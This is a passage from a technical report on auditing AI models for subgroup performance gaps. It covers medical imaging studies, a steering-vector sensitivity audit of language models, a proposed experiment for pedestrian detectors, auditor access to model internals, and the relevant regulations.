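A larger comparison, from October 2026, suggests the opposite. Bissoto and colleagues trained a network to recognise enlarged hearts and tested it on 22,281 chest X-rays. They compared 17 groups defined by recorded facts, such as sex, age or camera position, with 15 groups that a simplified version of Domino formed from CLIP embeddings and the network's predictions. Accuracy ranged from 80% to 94% across the recorded groups and from 61% to 92% across the discovered ones. In 8 of the 17 recorded groups and 11 of the 15 discovered groups, accuracy differed significantly from accuracy on all other X-rays.

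The discovered group with the lowest accuracy is less impressive than it looks. The network classified nearly everyone in it as ill, including 98% of the patients who had an enlarged heart and 98% of those who didn't, so its accuracy of 61% was about the share of the group who were ill. Because the clustering used the network's predictions, a tester might have found much the same group by sorting the X-rays by prediction. Excluding this group, the lowest accuracy among the discovered groups was 76%, only 4 points below the worst recorded group. Some discovered groups were also smaller than any recorded group, so their accuracy would vary more by chance.

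The second-worst group was more useful because it led the researchers to pacemakers. Retraining the network to do better on that group raised its balanced accuracy on X-rays with pacemakers from 70.0% to 73.2%. There were only 200 such X-rays, so the improvement could easily be due to chance.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Metadata*, combine the two approaches because they worry that doctors won't be able to tell from discovered groups what failed. Their method, CAPRA, predicts attributes such as age and image quality from a medical image, then uses a small labelled set to correct the predicted probabilities. Adding it to five training methods on eye, skin and chest images improved accuracy on the worst group in 14 of 15 cases. These experiments tested how well CAPRA repairs models, not how soon a tester would find a weakness.

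#### Inner activations against outputs

One study from 2026 does compare tests of a model's internals with tests of its outputs, but the models are language models. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, examined decisions about trials, credit, college admissions and medical diagnoses. For the output test, they changed the words that revealed a person's group and compared the decisions. For the internal test, they made the text neutral and changed the activations h instead:

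h′ = (h − ρv̂) + λv

v is the direction that represents a concept such as gender, v̂ is the same direction scaled to length 1, and ρ is how far h already lies along it. The subtraction removes the concept. λ, which is between −1 and 1, sets how much of the concept to put back and in which direction.

The internal test consistently showed that decisions depended substantially on protected attributes, even where the output test suggested little or no bias. Changing the input text in a different way then confirmed risks that the first output test had missed. The internal test therefore gave a warning, but an output test with the right inputs could also find the failure. The internal test also needs a concept to look for, and it measures how sensitive a decision is to that concept, not how often the model is wrong.

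#### Equal label budgets

No vision study appears to have given the two kinds of audit the same label budget. The user study comes close, because every method started from the same labelled photographs and each student looked at 20 images per group. But its baseline was a random selection of errors rather than a test of named groups.

*Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) measured how many labels a program needed to learn to recognise a group, though it used text rather than images. The program chose comments for a person to mark as inside or outside the group, and learned from the answers. For comments that readers had marked "disagree", a small neural network using a language model's raw activations reached 85.8% accuracy after 250 of the 12,504 available labels. With sparse autoencoder features, the same kind of network needed 1,460 labels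 to reach its best accuracy, 82.2%. But a simpler classifier did better with the sparse features, reaching 83.0% after 1,000 labels, compared with 81.0% after 3,500 on raw activations.

This experiment measured how easily a program can learn the boundary of a group that people had already defined. It compared two kinds of representation but did not compare either with output testing.

### The experiment that pedestrian detection lacks

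A fair experiment would start with weaknesses of known size. Researchers could train one detector with children as 3% of the pedestrians in its training images, and others with 1%, 0.3% and none. They should replace whole photographs that contain children with photographs of similar streets without them, because a detector would learn to treat children as background if only the boxes around children were deleted.

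The audits should use the same images throughout, with children making up 3% of the pedestrians. A separate reference set, with every person labelled by group, would supply the true miss rates. The gap in miss rates between children and adults of the same pixel height should grow as children's share of the training data falls. If it doesn't, the researchers haven't created the weakness, and failing to find it doesn't count against an audit.

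The images should also include a rare group that the detector finds as easily as anyone else, perhaps people in yellow coats. An audit that only detects rarity would wrongly flag this group. The researchers would have to confirm that the detector does not miss these people more often than others. Measuring a miss rate of 24% with a margin of error of 5 percentage points takes about 280 people from the group.

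A comparison using only children would be too easy for ordinary subgroup testing, because every tester knows to check them. Someone outside the audit teams should also choose groups unlikely to be on a standard list, such as people kneeling or carrying large boxes, and remove images of them from some training sets. The teams shouldn't know which groups are weak.

#### The audits

At least five audits should run on every detector:

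- counting misses in a fixed list of groups
- sorting pedestrians by pixel height, without any other information
- clustering CLIP embeddings of each person
- clustering the detector's own activations for the same people, with the same algorithm
- labelling the frames that an introspection monitor flags

The third and fourth audits differ only in their embeddings, so comparing them would show whether the detector's inner layers add anything. Both should use human-drawn boxes, so that people the detector misses have embeddings too.

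The fixed-list audit should use labels as efficiently as the others. In *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026) describe a method in which a strong outside model guesses the correct answers for all the images and people label only a selection. In a simple version, suppose the guesses imply that the detector missed 35% of 1,000 children. If people check 100 of those children at random and find nine more misses than the guesses implied for that group, the estimate rises by 9 points to 44%. The full method also chooses which cases to label and adjusts for that choice. In tests on tabular data and image classification, it gave narrower confidence intervals than existing methods and needed fewer labels.

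The comparison must count every label, including those used to train the monitor and to confirm a suspected weakness. Drawing a box takes longer than judging someone's age, so the researchers should record the annotators' time as well as the number of labels. They could compare the audits after 500, 1,000, 2,000, 5,000 and 10,000 labelled pedestrians. Random labelling would need about 1,700 to include 50 children, roughly enough to detect a 20-point gap, so an audit that finds the weakness after 500 would need less than a third as many labels.

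#### Scoring and repetition

A finding should count only if the team states a rule that other people can apply to new pedestrians and the detector performs poorly on the whole group in the reference set. Otherwise, an audit could get credit for 20 missed people who happen to carry umbrellas. Researchers should compare children with adults of the same pixel height, and separately report the gap without height matching.

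Each audit would get three scores: the share of real weaknesses it found, the number of false alarms, and the number of labels used before its first correct finding. Some runs will never make a correct finding. The researchers should record the label count for those runs as "more than 10,000" and compare medians, because leaving them out would favor an audit that succeeds quickly but rarely.

Researchers should repeat the training and the audits with different random seeds. Distinguishing an 80% audit success rate from a 60% one takes about 80 independent detectors per audit. Running all the audits on the same detectors should reduce that number, but five seeds would still be too few.

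The researchers should also decide what counts as a win before seeing any results. A reasonable standard would be that an audit must find the failures with half as many labels as the next-best audit and raise no more false alarms.

| Result | What it would favour |
|---|---|
| Clustering the detector's own activations wins, including against CLIP | Auditing internal representations, and giving auditors access to them |
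| CLIP clustering does as well or better | Automated grouping, without access to the detector's inner layers |
| The fixed list wins for every group on it, and clustering wins for the others | Using the list first and clustering afterwards |
| Sorting by pixel height finds the children's gap just as early | Testing by size before trying anything more complicated |
| The monitor wins after its training labels are counted | Screening new footage before people label it |

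If an audit also flags the people in yellow coats, its other findings are less trustworthy, even if it produced them early. Existing evidence on rare groups suggests that the second result is more likely than the first, but that evidence comes from classifiers.

### Who can look inside?

The developer can run any of these audits. An outside tester who has only the detector's boxes for a set of images can count misses and cluster CLIP embeddings. Clustering the detector's own activations requires either its weights or activations computed by the developer, and car manufacturers often provide neither.

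According to Cyberey and colleagues, Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that auditors should have access to the weights, activations and gradients of AI systems so that they can search for a wider range of possible failures and study the mechanisms behind them. Cyberey and colleagues add that companies may train a model to pass the tests they expect without fixing the underlying problem. A fixed set of street images would allow this, though testers could also respond by collecting new images and keeping them secret.

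Developers have serious reasons to refuse auditors access to a model's internals. The weights are expensive to produce, and a leak would give them to competitors. Gradients help attackers as much as auditors, because anyone who has them can search for small changes to an image that make the detector miss a pedestrian. Retraining also changes the inner layers, so an auditor may have to repeat the work for each release.

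Auditors could avoid some of these risks by running their programs on the developer's computers and taking away only the results. The developer would still have to trust the programs, and the auditors would have to trust that they were examining the same model that runs in the car.

On present evidence, outsiders have a stronger case for demanding the detector's boxes and confidence scores on images they choose than for demanding its activations. Those outputs would let them measure performance gaps between subgroups that nobody can now measure in commercial systems. Access to activations is easier to justify once they have found a gap and need to know whether the backbone or a later stage causes it.

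### Does anyone have to test subgroups?

The main rules for automatic emergency braking require tests of the whole car. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's 2024 standard includes track tests with adult and child dummies. UN Regulation 152, which European countries use to approve emergency braking in cars, also requires tests with a pedestrian dummy. A car that fails to brake for the dummy can fail the test, but neither rule limits how much miss rates can differ between groups of real people.

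ISO/PAS 8800, published by the International Organization for Standardization in 2024, is a specification for the safety of artificial intelligence in road vehicles. It is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. Gannamaneni and colleagues list it among documents that stress complete, good-quality data, usually organised around an operational design domain, which describes the conditions in which a system should work. If that description mentions children at night, testers have a reason to report results for them. But complete data doesn't guarantee equal performance, since a developer could collect plenty of images of children and still release a detector that misses them more often than adults.

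In medicine, developers may report little about subgroups even when a regulator reviews their products. Bissoto and colleagues cite a review of AI medical devices approved in the United States, which found that fewer than 19% came with information on age subgroups and fewer than 4% with information on race or ethnicity.

The European Union's AI Act goes further for high-risk medical systems, setting duties on data governance, robustness, human oversight and monitoring after release. Bissoto and colleagues argue that subgroup discovery could help developers meet some of them. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026). Even then, most of those duties will not apply directly to cars, which the Act leaves largely to vehicle-approval law.
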